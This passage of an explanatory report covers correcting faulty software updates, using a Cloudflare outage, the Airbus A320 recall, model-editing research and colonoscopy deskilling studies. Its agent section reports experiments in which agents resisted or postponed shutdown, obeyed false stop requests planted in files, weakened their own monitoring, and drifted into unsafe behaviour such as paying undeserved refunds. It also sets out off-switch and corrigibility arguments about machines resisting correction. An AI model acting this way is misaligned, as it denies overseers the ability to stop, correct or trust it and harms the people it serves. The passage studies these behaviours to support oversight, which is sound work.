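Cloudflare has since moved these files to staged release with automatic rollback. If software can't read a new file, it keeps using the last good one. If there is no good file, each service either blocks traffic or lets it through unchecked, depending on what engineers chose for it in advance. Some of the company's repair tools had depended on the network they were supposed to repair, so it also built backup access for 18 important services. More than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026.

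These protections work best when a bad file makes the software fail. On Cloudflare's older software, the same file caused no crash but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real visitors. A wrong dose limit would also load without an error, so an automatic rollback has to monitor outputs, such as the number of warnings per day, as well as whether the software is running.

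Cloudflare sends changes to one of its systems to non-paying customers first. A hospital can't treat some patients as less important, so it should choose a first ward with experienced staff who know how the old version behaved, and with enough kinds of patient to expose a fault. If the first ward treats only adults, nobody will try the children's doses until the second stage.

### The Airbus A320 recall

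On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. BEA, the French accident investigation agency, says in its notice *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and 4 cabin crew had minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

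The suspected cause was the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which controls surfaces on the tail and wings. Each aircraft has two. On 28 November, Airbus's *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) warned airlines that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. Dewi Daniels explains for the Safety-Critical Systems Club that a single high-energy particle can flip a bit of computer memory from 0 to 1. In the worst case, the elevators could move hard enough to load the aircraft beyond its structural strength. Airbus had found no such weakness in the earlier software.

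EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), issued the same day, made a weaker claim about the cause, calling the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor". It still required airlines to fix each affected aircraft before flying it after 29 November, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop.

About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. By 1 December, fewer than 100 still needed the fix, according to Airbus (2025). On most of the affected aircraft, a technician could load the previous version, L103+, into one computer, confirm its part number, and then do the same with the other. Airbus allowed three hours of labour for this.

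Technicians could not reverse the update this way on other aircraft. Some had computers that could not accept new software on board, and some lacked the equipment to load it, so technicians had to replace both computers. According to a Reuters report carried by CTV News, about two-thirds of the affected aircraft needed only a software change, and more than 1,000 might need new hardware. The Colombian airline Avianca, with over 70% of its fleet affected, stopped selling tickets for travel before 9 December.

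The airlines also had to know which aircraft had which version. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 American aircraft, and the agency estimated that about 550 of them had the affected configuration. Airlines could identify those aircraft by part number. A hospital that can't list which version each ward has would have to treat all its wards as affected.

### When going back is unsafe

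Restoring the old version may bring back a flaw that the update was meant to fix. Airbus had introduced L104 to support a package called "Safety Beyond Standard", so airlines that removed it presumably gave up some intended safety benefit. That was reasonable because the fault they were removing could break the aircraft. It would be harder to justify restoring hospital software with a security hole that attackers already know about to get rid of a few false alarms.

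The systems around the old version may also have changed since it was replaced. If the hospital in the specimen notice restored the old lactate threshold but kept its laboratory's new test, the false alarms would begin. An old version may also be unable to read records saved in a new format, or may rely on a drug code that no longer exists. The hospital has to restore a set of parts that work together, or adapt the old version first. Documents can also obstruct a reversal. Airbus had to tell airlines to disregard restrictions in its parts catalogue on which computers could replace which, until it could revise them.

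Staff who have learnt the new version need notice of a rollback, as they would of any other update. Air New Zealand's correction of its waypoint was close to a rollback, and nobody told the crew. The emergency directive for the A320 did not mention the flight manual. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced it the following July, gave airlines seven days to amend the manual in line with instructions that Airbus had first issued in November. If hospital staff have spent a month training on a new procedure, correcting one step may be safer than restoring the old procedure.

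When no earlier version is safe, the hospital can switch off the faulty function, as Michigan did with its sepsis alarm, or build a new version that corrects only the fault. People under pressure tend to skip tests on an emergency repair, so the fixed set of test cases should be ready to run within minutes. Staff should also practise the rollback in advance, because it is a change that needs testing too.

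### Correcting the source

A rollback makes the system safe for the moment, but the error remains at its source. How hard it is to remove depends on which of the four places that is.

If the error is in a data table, the pharmacist can correct the one wrong entry. This is better than keeping the old table, because the update that introduced one wrong maximum dose may also have introduced 200 correct ones. Most of the work is finding every copy of the wrong entry. Correcting a written rule takes more care, because a change made for one patient can alter the results for others. Ripple-down rules limit this problem.

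To correct a faulty guideline that a language model consults, someone has to replace the document, rebuild the index that the software searches, and remove any summaries or notes based on the old text. They should then ask the model about the guideline in several ways, because it may still answer from what it learnt in training.

Retraining from corrected data is the most thorough way to fix a fault in a model's weights, but it is slow and can introduce negative flips. Fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on a smaller set of examples, is quicker. Direct editing tries to change one fact and leave everything else alone.

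### Editing a model's weights

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts editing methods into four families. One adds a separate memory to the model, another fine-tunes the model within tight limits, and a third trains a second network to predict the right change. The fourth, locate-then-edit, finds the layers that seem to hold the fact being edited, then calculates a change to their weights.

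In simplified form, a layer multiplies an incoming signal by a grid of weights, W. Let *k* be the signal that arises when the model reads about a certain drug, and *v* the outgoing signal that would lead it to the right dose. The method looks for a change, Δ, such that:

(W + Δ) × *k* = *v*, while Δ × *k′* stays close to 0 for the signals *k′* of other facts

The first part inserts the new fact and the second protects the old ones. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once. AlphaEdit limits Δ to changes that should have no effect on a sample of existing knowledge.

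Yang and colleagues found that early tests of model editing, which showed success rates of about 96%, were too easy. As the edited model answered, the tests gave it the correct words up to that point, even if it had just produced a wrong one, and cut off the answer at the right length. When the researchers let a small Llama 2 model answer normally, six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5% of its wrong answers, with individual methods ranging from 1% to 61%. These figures are for one edit at a time. After 1,000 edits in a row, current methods succeeded about 10% of the time.

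Edits that work may not survive later training. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited several models, fine-tuned them on unrelated material, and tested the edits again. In one case the success rate fell from 93% to 50%. The result depended heavily on the model. After 1,000 edits with MEMIT, fine-tuning all the weights left GPT-J's success rate at about 99% but cut Llama 2's from 51% to 10%.

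Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, also found that models lose edited facts more easily than facts from their original training. They report that freezing the edited layers during fine-tuning considerably improves retention of the edits. But Cheng and colleagues found that more edits disappeared when they trained only the other layers than when they trained all of them. Until someone explains the difference, a developer who freezes the edited layers still has to test every edit afterwards.

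Editing can also damage abilities that nobody meant to change. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to a small model with a cautious form of fine-tuning. The model's score on a broad multiple-choice exam did not change, but it became worse at deciding whether to believe a document that contradicted its memory, even on facts outside the edits. Its error rate on the most confident quarter of these decisions rose from 22% to 34%.

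Anand then had the model answer questions using retrieved documents, and its accuracy fell from 59% to 47%. The test was harsh, since every question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. The result still matters to a hospital, because if a developer edits an assistant's weights to correct some doses, the assistant might become worse at using the guidelines it searches.

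After 1,000 edits, three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried fell to the level of guessing on the exam, even though tests of the edits still showed complete success. Better methods may avoid this decline. In *ManiEdit* (2026), two existing methods reduced a model's accuracy on three language tasks to almost zero within 100 edits, and a third did so by 500. The paper's new method kept accuracy close to its original level after 500 edits. But the method's inventors ran this test, and Anand's exam scores show that a model can keep its general abilities and still lose a more specific one.

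All these experiments used fairly small models, and Cheng and colleagues saw signs that larger ones retain edits better. For now, direct editing is a poor way to correct a medical fact. A hospital should keep facts that change often in tables or documents, where a person can read them. If the error is in the weights, a separate rule can block the wrong answer until the developer has retrained the model and compared it with the old version.

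### Corrections that disappear

A later update can undo a working correction. The supplier's next dose table may overwrite a local change the supplier didn't know about. Retraining on records from the weeks when doctors followed a wrong dose limit may teach a model that the resulting low doses are normal practice. An edit to a model's weights may fade when the developer fine-tunes the model for another purpose. In each case the new version passes its ordinary tests because none of them covers the old fault.

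The hospital should therefore report the fault to whoever maintains the source, and turn each correction into a permanent test that every later version must pass before release. This is an invented record for the dose table:

| Correction 212 | |
|---|---|
| Fault | The March update applied the maximum dose for illness A to every use of the drug. |
| Correction | Illness B now has its own, higher maximum. |
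| New test | A patient with illness B takes the standard dose for it. No warning should appear. |
| Neighbouring test | A patient with illness A takes the same dose. A warning should appear. |
| Reason | The guideline for illness B recommends this dose. (The record links to the guideline and names the pharmacist who checked it.) |
| Reconsider if | The guideline changes. |

The neighbouring test catches a later update that makes the first test pass by removing the warning for everyone. For a language model, the tests should use several wordings and let the model answer freely, since the easy tests that Yang and colleagues criticised would miss many failures. Both tests, like other test cases, must stay out of the training data.

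One fault can justify more than one test. After the July failure, CrowdStrike wrote automated tests that put a real condition in every field of every existing type of content, not just in the 21st field, and it now requires the same tests for new types.

Recording the reason for a test matters because tests also become outdated. If a new trial shows that the higher dose is dangerous, the test in the example will block the right update. A reviewer who knows why the test exists can then remove it with confidence, rather than guessing from a number alone. Nobody knows for certain why Air New Zealand's waypoint lay in McMurdo Sound, partly because no such record existed. Cloudflare now links each of its engineering rules to a document that explains it, and uses AI to check new code against the rules and refer possible violations to a person.

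### Finding the decisions made under the fault

Correcting the software does not help the patients it has already affected. To find them, the hospital first works out when each ward started and stopped using the faulty version. These dates can differ between wards after a staged release, and the start date is usually well before anyone noticed a problem.

Next, it runs the corrected version on every case from that period and lists the cases where the result differs. Suppose doctors wrote 20,000 prescriptions under the wrong maximum dose, and the corrected table gives a different result for 150 of them. According to the records, in 110 of these cases the doctor dismissed the false warning and the patient got the right dose. In the other 40 the doctor lowered the dose, so a pharmacist should review those patients first, starting with those still taking the drug.

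Rerunning past cases is even more important when the fault removed warnings, because there are no dismissed warnings to search for. It works only if the hospital has stored the information the software used at the time. If a later blood test has overwritten a patient's kidney function, the rerun will use the newer value and won't show whether the patient should have had a warning at the time. With continuous updating, the hospital also needs to know which version produced each output, since dozens of versions may have been used during the period.

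Wrong outputs can also spread beyond the system that produced them. A lowered dose may appear in a discharge letter, and the patient's family doctor may go on prescribing it for years. Other models may have been retrained on the same records. During the Cloudflare outage, the company's email filter became less able to detect spam and failed to move some messages automatically. Staff later reviewed and corrected all the affected messages. A hospital can do the same for prescriptions that are still active. If a patient has already finished an inadequate course of treatment, a doctor has to decide whether to repeat it and should tell the patient what happened.

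## Keeping a self-updating AI agent open to correction

Finding out when an AI agent changed is harder than looking up when a hospital ward received a new dose table. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a database, a web browser or an email account. Many agents save notes on how a task went and consult them before the next one, so an agent may handle the same request differently from one day to the next even though nobody has released a new version.

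### How agents change without retraining

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, name four parts of an agent that can change: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow. Changing the model means retraining it. The other three can change while the model's weights stay the same:

- After a task, the agent condenses what it did and how it went into a short note. Before a later task, software finds the most relevant notes and gives them to the model with the request. Some agents also distil their notes into general written instructions.
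- The agent writes a small program for one task and keeps it as a skill for later ones, or downloads a program that somebody else has published.
- The agent rearranges its own steps, for example by producing three solutions and choosing among them.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe the role of memory with a formula that amounts to this:

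output = model(request + retrieved notes)

Although the model is locked, the agent changes continuously because its notes are still being updated. A hospital's test of the model in January therefore does not cover the agent it uses in June.

### From one refund to a rule

Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable for the first 50 rounds. Then a customer unreasonably demanded a refund, the agent paid it, and the customer gave the agent a high rating. By round 60, the agent's safety had collapsed.

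The agent had stored the case and its rating as a success. When another customer complained, the software retrieved the case because it was similar, and the model followed the example. Nobody had attacked the agent or told it to be generous. The rating measured whether customers were pleased, not whether the company owed them a refund. A customer who gets an undeserved refund is likely to give a high rating too, which adds another success to the memory.

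If a manager cancels one of these refunds, the note stays in the agent's memory, and the agent will retrieve it for the next complaint.

### How memory weakens refusals

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through a standard set of software repairs three times and draw strategies from them. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% when given the strategies. The share of requests for which it produced the harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

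They also wrote 40 short histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, and gave them to seven leading models as memories. Several of the models took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases, but none did so without the memories. A medical agent that had learnt that reassurance pleased patients advised a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Because the researchers wrote the histories to encourage shortcuts, these figures don't show how often real agents go wrong.

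Zhao and colleagues had agents collect notes only from harmless tasks, such as finding things on websites or moving objects around a simulated house, and then gave the agents harmful requests. All seven models became less safe on all three sets of tests, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the safest of them on one set of web tasks, went from carrying out 17% of the harmful requests to 23%.

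The notes recorded how to complete tasks but not when to stop. On web tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests without notes and 51% with them. To test whether longer prompts caused the increase, Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, and GPT-4o carried out 38% of harmful requests on the same tasks. Retrieving more notes at a time made the agents less safe, even though each note was harmless.

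Saved tools also carry errors into later tasks. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task and then a similar one with a security risk, such as unpacking an archive built to overwrite system files. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases, either because the saved tool was insecure or because they used a sound tool carelessly.

The remedies helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, the refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Zhao and colleagues found that notes about past refusals limited the harm but also led agents to refuse harmless tasks more often. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, so the percentages are dated.

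### The off-switch game

An agent that updates itself needs people who can stop and correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to work out when a machine has a reason to allow this. The machine's goal is to do what is good for a person, but it has incomplete information about what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

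Suppose an agent finds two hospital records that seem to belong to the same patient. Merging them is worth +10 if they match and −20 if they don't. The agent estimates a 60% chance that they match. It can ask a records clerk, who makes the wrong decision 20% of the time.

- Merging at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Asking is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, because the clerk allows 80% of the right merges and 20% of the wrong ones.
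- Switching off is worth 0.

The agent should therefore ask. Now suppose it learns more about how the hospital keeps its records, and its estimate rises to 95%.

| Estimated chance that the merge is right | Merge at once | Ask the clerk | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 7.4 | 0 |

The agent now does better by not asking. Wrong merges have become rare, and although the clerk would still catch most of them, the clerk would also block a fifth of the right ones. With these payoffs, the agent asks when its estimate is between about 33% and 89%, switches off below that range, and acts alone above it.

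If the clerk never made mistakes, asking would be worth 9.5 at an estimate of 95%, more than acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general: a machine that is unsure whether an action is good always gains by letting a perfectly rational person decide. When people make mistakes, the result depends on how uncertain the machine is and how often they err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. (They assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, while the clerk's error rate is fixed. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of error.)

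### Fully updated deference

The second row of the table illustrates an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known as the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that defers to people because they know something it doesn't can learn it by watching them. Once it has learnt all it can, it has no reason to defer. A machine that foresees this may resist being switched off even before then, because it expects to do better later if it keeps running.

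This can do harm when the agent learns the wrong thing. Suppose the true chance that the records match is still 60%, but the agent believes it is 95%. The agent merges them at once and loses 2 on average, whereas asking would have gained 3.2. Because the agent has stopped asking, the clerk no longer has a chance to correct it.

The machine may also be uncertain about the wrong question. The blog essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the humorous example of an AI that tries to serve human preferences by filling the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure which colour that is, but takes for granted that people want paperclips.

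One reply is that an agent that has learnt correctly should stop asking, since nobody wants to approve every obvious merge. On this view, the real problem is getting the agent to learn the right goal, which is a problem for every other approach to AI safety too. This is a fair defence of uncertainty as one part of a safe design, but it doesn't help a hospital manager, who can't tell from the agent's confidence whether it has learnt correctly.

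A designer could instead keep the agent less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that such an agent is easier to correct but less useful, and that the loss in usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also acknowledge that their model doesn't account for an agent that has other ways to find out what people want. It may disable the switch first, learn what it needs, and then decide.

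A mistaken belief about the person can also stop the agent from asking. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites an analysis by Ryan Carey of machines with wrong assumptions about human rationality or values. In the records example, if the estimate is 80% and the agent wrongly believes that the clerk decides no better than a coin toss, it values asking at 2 and acting at 4. It therefore merges the records, even though asking is worth 5.6 at the clerk's true error rate.

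### Corrigibility

Yudkowsky and others had raised a similar doubt before the off-switch game appeared. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. The system must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or shut it down. It must not deceive or manipulate its makers, and it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. Any new systems it builds must also be open to correction.

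Uncertainty about goals may not be enough to keep a machine open to correction. Suppose programmers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by saying when they are dissatisfied. The machine might accept some information from them, such as whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. But it would still resist if they tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people.

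Soares and colleagues then try to design a goal for a machine with a shutdown button. If being shut down is worth less to the machine than continuing, it has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button. If being shut down is worth more, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. The obvious solution is to make the two outcomes equal by adding a correction to the value of shutting down:

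correction = expected value if nobody presses the button − expected value of shutting down

This removes the simple reasons to interfere, but Soares and colleagues found two flaws. The first appears when the machine has a bet worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But the machine could build an arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value when the button is unpressed is 10. The correction makes being shut down worth 10 as well, so the machine builds the arm.

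The second flaw matters more for agents that save their own tools. Suppose the machine writes software to control heavy equipment. The correction compensates the machine for whatever it loses in a shutdown, so it gains nothing by making that software obey the shutdown button and won't make even the slight effort required. Similarly, an agent that stops on command may have left a scheduled program running.

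Later work has made progress. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way of modifying any goal so that the machine neither resists shutdown nor tries to cause it, with an extension for new agents the machine creates. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks the machine's values so that no gain in a lower one can outweigh a loss in a higher one. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), this ranking meets the criteria for corrigibility without relying on uncertainty about people's preferences. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible machine is not necessarily beneficial; for example, a machine that always stops on command can still do harm if nobody realises they should stop it.

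Stopping immediately isn't always right. Soares and colleagues ask whether a machine should give up control of heavy equipment at once if doing so endangers people nearby. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the desired behaviour relative to particular circumstances, so it can allow for such cases.

### When each side has private information

In the original game, the person knows everything the machine knows. In practice, a doctor may have examined a patient, while only the agent has read the patient's full records. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study such cases in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, an agent has code for deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

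| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person has to decide from the version alone. On average, running the code loses 1 on version 1.0 and gains 2 on version 2.0, so the person allows it only on 2.0. The average payoff over all cases is then 1.

The agent and the person do better if the agent asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking. The person again allows the code only on version 2.0, and the average rises to 1.75. So even a well-meaning agent working with a perfectly rational person can have a reason not to ask.

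Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or letting the agent send a limited message, sometimes leads the agent to ask less often. But if the agent can tell the person everything it has observed, always asking is one of the best policies. In the example, the person would then run the code only in the two cases where doing so brings a gain, for an average of 2. An approval screen should therefore show the facts behind a proposal as well as the proposal. However, the model includes no penalty for asking, and a busy doctor may not have time to read everything an agent has observed.

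### Whether agents stop when told

Language models don't necessarily calculate like the machines in these games, so researchers also have to test how the models behave. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into recorded agent sessions and ran 63,000 tests on seven recent models. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

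The agents usually stopped when asked, failing to do so in 0.8% of tests on one set of software tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on the second set. No model complied every time, and some carried on even after the signature check had confirmed the request. Kimi K3, for example, postponed a shutdown because its repair was "complete and unsubmitted". Some failures may be misunderstandings, since nearly a fifth of those in the developer sessions came from agents that agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

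Without the signature check, Fable 5's failures on the second set of tasks rose from 0% to 23%. Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop requests in files the agents read during their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, also obeyed 26 of 32 false ones, while Fable 5 obeyed one. An agent that can't verify who sent a request will tend either to ignore genuine requests or to obey false ones.

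### Evidence and pressure

An agent should accept a factual correction that comes with evidence but keep a right answer when someone merely insists that it is wrong. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested both behaviors in four small open models. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", the models abandoned between 17% and 74% of their right answers. When they received a note with supporting evidence, they corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong ones.

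Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure. Three of the four yielded less to pressure on all four sets of questions, but on three of those sets they also became less responsive to evidence by at least one measure. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 yielded to pressure 33 percentage points less often on a fact-checking task, but its rate of accepting evidence fell by about 50 points. The fourth model yielded more after the training.

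The conflict is not inevitable, since Llama 3.1 improved in both respects on one set of questions. Training for both at once reduced the conflict but did not remove it. One likely reason is that the two behaviours rely on many of the same parts of the network. On one set of questions, they shared 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in each.

Developers who make a model more resistant to pressure should therefore test separately whether it still accepts good corrections. How people present the evidence also matters. When the same note appeared as the user's own opinion, the models corrected only 40% to 56% of their wrong answers. A nurse correcting an agent may succeed more often by attaching the guideline than by paraphrasing it.

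Stopping an agent and teaching it should have different requirements. An order to stop needs proof of who gave it but no justification, because an unnecessary pause usually does little harm. A correction that the agent will save and apply to other patients needs evidence, even if it comes from a senior doctor.

### What to build into the agent

If the agent stores its memory as text, people can find the refund note, see which task it came from, and delete it. But reading the notes wouldn't have revealed the problem Zhao and colleagues found, because each note was harmless on its own and the danger came from their combination. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that once an agent has adapted to a malicious entry, people may be unable to tell that entry from a legitimate memory. The operator also has to test the whole agent regularly with requests it should refuse. Shao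 and colleagues tested after every tenth round, which was often enough to narrow the cause to ten interactions. If the agent fails a test, the operator can restore its memory to what it was at the last test it passed.

Requiring approval for every note would soon overwhelm reviewers, because an agent that handles 200 requests a day might write 200 notes. The agent could discard most of them after the task and submit only those it proposes to keep. As with dose tables, the agent's authority to save a note or tool should depend on the harm it could do. The agent might save the location of a file by itself, while a person approves any new tool and any note about when to pay a refund. The reviewer should see the original case, because a note such as "refunds resolve complaints" can seem reasonable to someone who hasn't read the complaint behind it.

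Expiry dates on an agent's notes limit how long an unnoticed mistake can last, unless the agent keeps repeating the mistake in new notes. If a mistaken note about refunds expires after 30 days, the refunds it prompted will already have produced newer notes with the same lesson. The software should therefore record which notes influenced each decision, so that deleting a note also flags the later ones that followed from it.

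Useful lessons can disappear too. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that new memories can displace older ones that the agent still needs. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* warns that this can happen to memories about safety as notes about completing tasks accumulate. Lasting prohibitions therefore belong in instructions the agent can't edit, and expired notes belong in an archive from which a person can restore them.

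Permissions are the most dependable protection because they don't rely on the agent's judgement. If the payment system rejects any refund above £50 without a manager's approval, it makes no difference how confident the agent is or what it remembers. In the off-switch game, this removes the agent's option of acting at once. The stop command, logs and monitoring software should likewise run under an account that the agent can't control. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. Any tools the agent writes should have no more access than the agent itself, and the stop command should end them too.

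Soares and colleagues object to relying on restraints, because a machine smarter than its makers may find a way around them. They would rather build one that has no reason to resist correction. That is a good long-term aim, but an operator running an agent today can set its permissions but not verify its motives.

Permissions also can't prevent harm from actions the agent is allowed to take. For example, the medical agent told a gunshot victim to breathe deeply, which required only permission to reply.

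## Keeping people skilled enough to judge an update

Advice like that, or a wrong dose limit that passes every test, does harm unless somebody recognises the error. People can catch such faults only if they still know the work, and Bainbridge's argument suggests that those who only approve a machine's revisions will gradually forget it.

When a pharmacist who used to set dose limits loses that skill, researchers call it deskilling. Deskilling mainly damages the ability to check updates, but it also makes correcting them harder. The pharmacist may still sense that a proposed limit is odd and report it, but may no longer be able to say why it is wrong or what should replace it.

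A newcomer who never learnt to set limits can't check a limit against their own judgement, and has little knowledge of their own to contribute to the system.

A whole profession can also stop producing new knowledge, for example if pharmacists everywhere stop investigating unexpected reactions. Even an attentive expert then has nothing new to tell the system, and reviewers have less independent evidence to check it against.

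### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the software was on, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

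The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the software arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

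Three months is a short time to forget such a long-held skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. If so, the doctors still knew what an adenoma looks like but had lost the habit of paying close attention.

The software may also not have caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each patient, but the researchers had no data on how long the inspections took. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the later patients may have differed in other ways. Five of the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the missing detections, according to a calculation from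 the published figures.

In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with the software, compared with 28.4% before they had it. Randomised trials had led people to expect a rise of about 8 points. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have searched less carefully whether the software was on or off. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% is also small enough to be chance.

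If the doctors did get worse, many trials have overstated the benefit of such software. A trial run only in the later period would have compared 25.3% with 22.4% and found an improvement. A hospital that tests an update by comparing staff with and without it could overstate the benefit in the same way, unless it knows how they performed before they had any software.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

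| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after the removal differed significantly from its results before. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and ordinary learning over two years could have hidden a loss.

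Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the software had gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the loss may be temporary. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), counts against this explanation. Half of a centre's examination units had the software, and detection without it did not decline over three years. But Pedersen and colleagues object that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

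*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Together, the colonoscopy studies give little reason to think that AI quickly destroys an expert's skill, but they don't rule out a smaller effect, that experts look less carefully while they are used to AI assistance.

### Which flying skills fade

Airline pilots have worked with automation for far longer, and some of their skills have lasted better than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

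The pilots' hand-flying skills were largely intact, although only two said they ever practised with all the automatic aids off. When they flew the arrival phase without those aids, they strayed from 1 of 48 assigned courses. They missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds, compared with 4 when the automation flew.

The pilots did much worse on the thinking tasks. The researchers took away the computer that tracks the route and had them navigate with older radio equipment. The pilots could still operate it, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Four of them read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud, and then failed to descend to it. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach. Only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without an error.

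The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly switched off the system that normally warns of failures.

| Fault | Pilots who remarked on it | Pilots who compared other instruments | Pilots who identified the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 |

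Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 still followed the faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times. Noticing a fault was not enough for these pilots, and it is not enough for a doctor who finds an updated system's advice strange. The doctor also has to compare the advice with something else before deciding whether the system or their own first impression is wrong.

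During the flights, the researchers asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and took longer to sort out the airspeed failure. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who keep following the flight while the computer navigates get enough mental practice to stay competent. The correlation doesn't prove this, since some pilots may be worse at both staying focused and flying. The study also had no earlier results for the same pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

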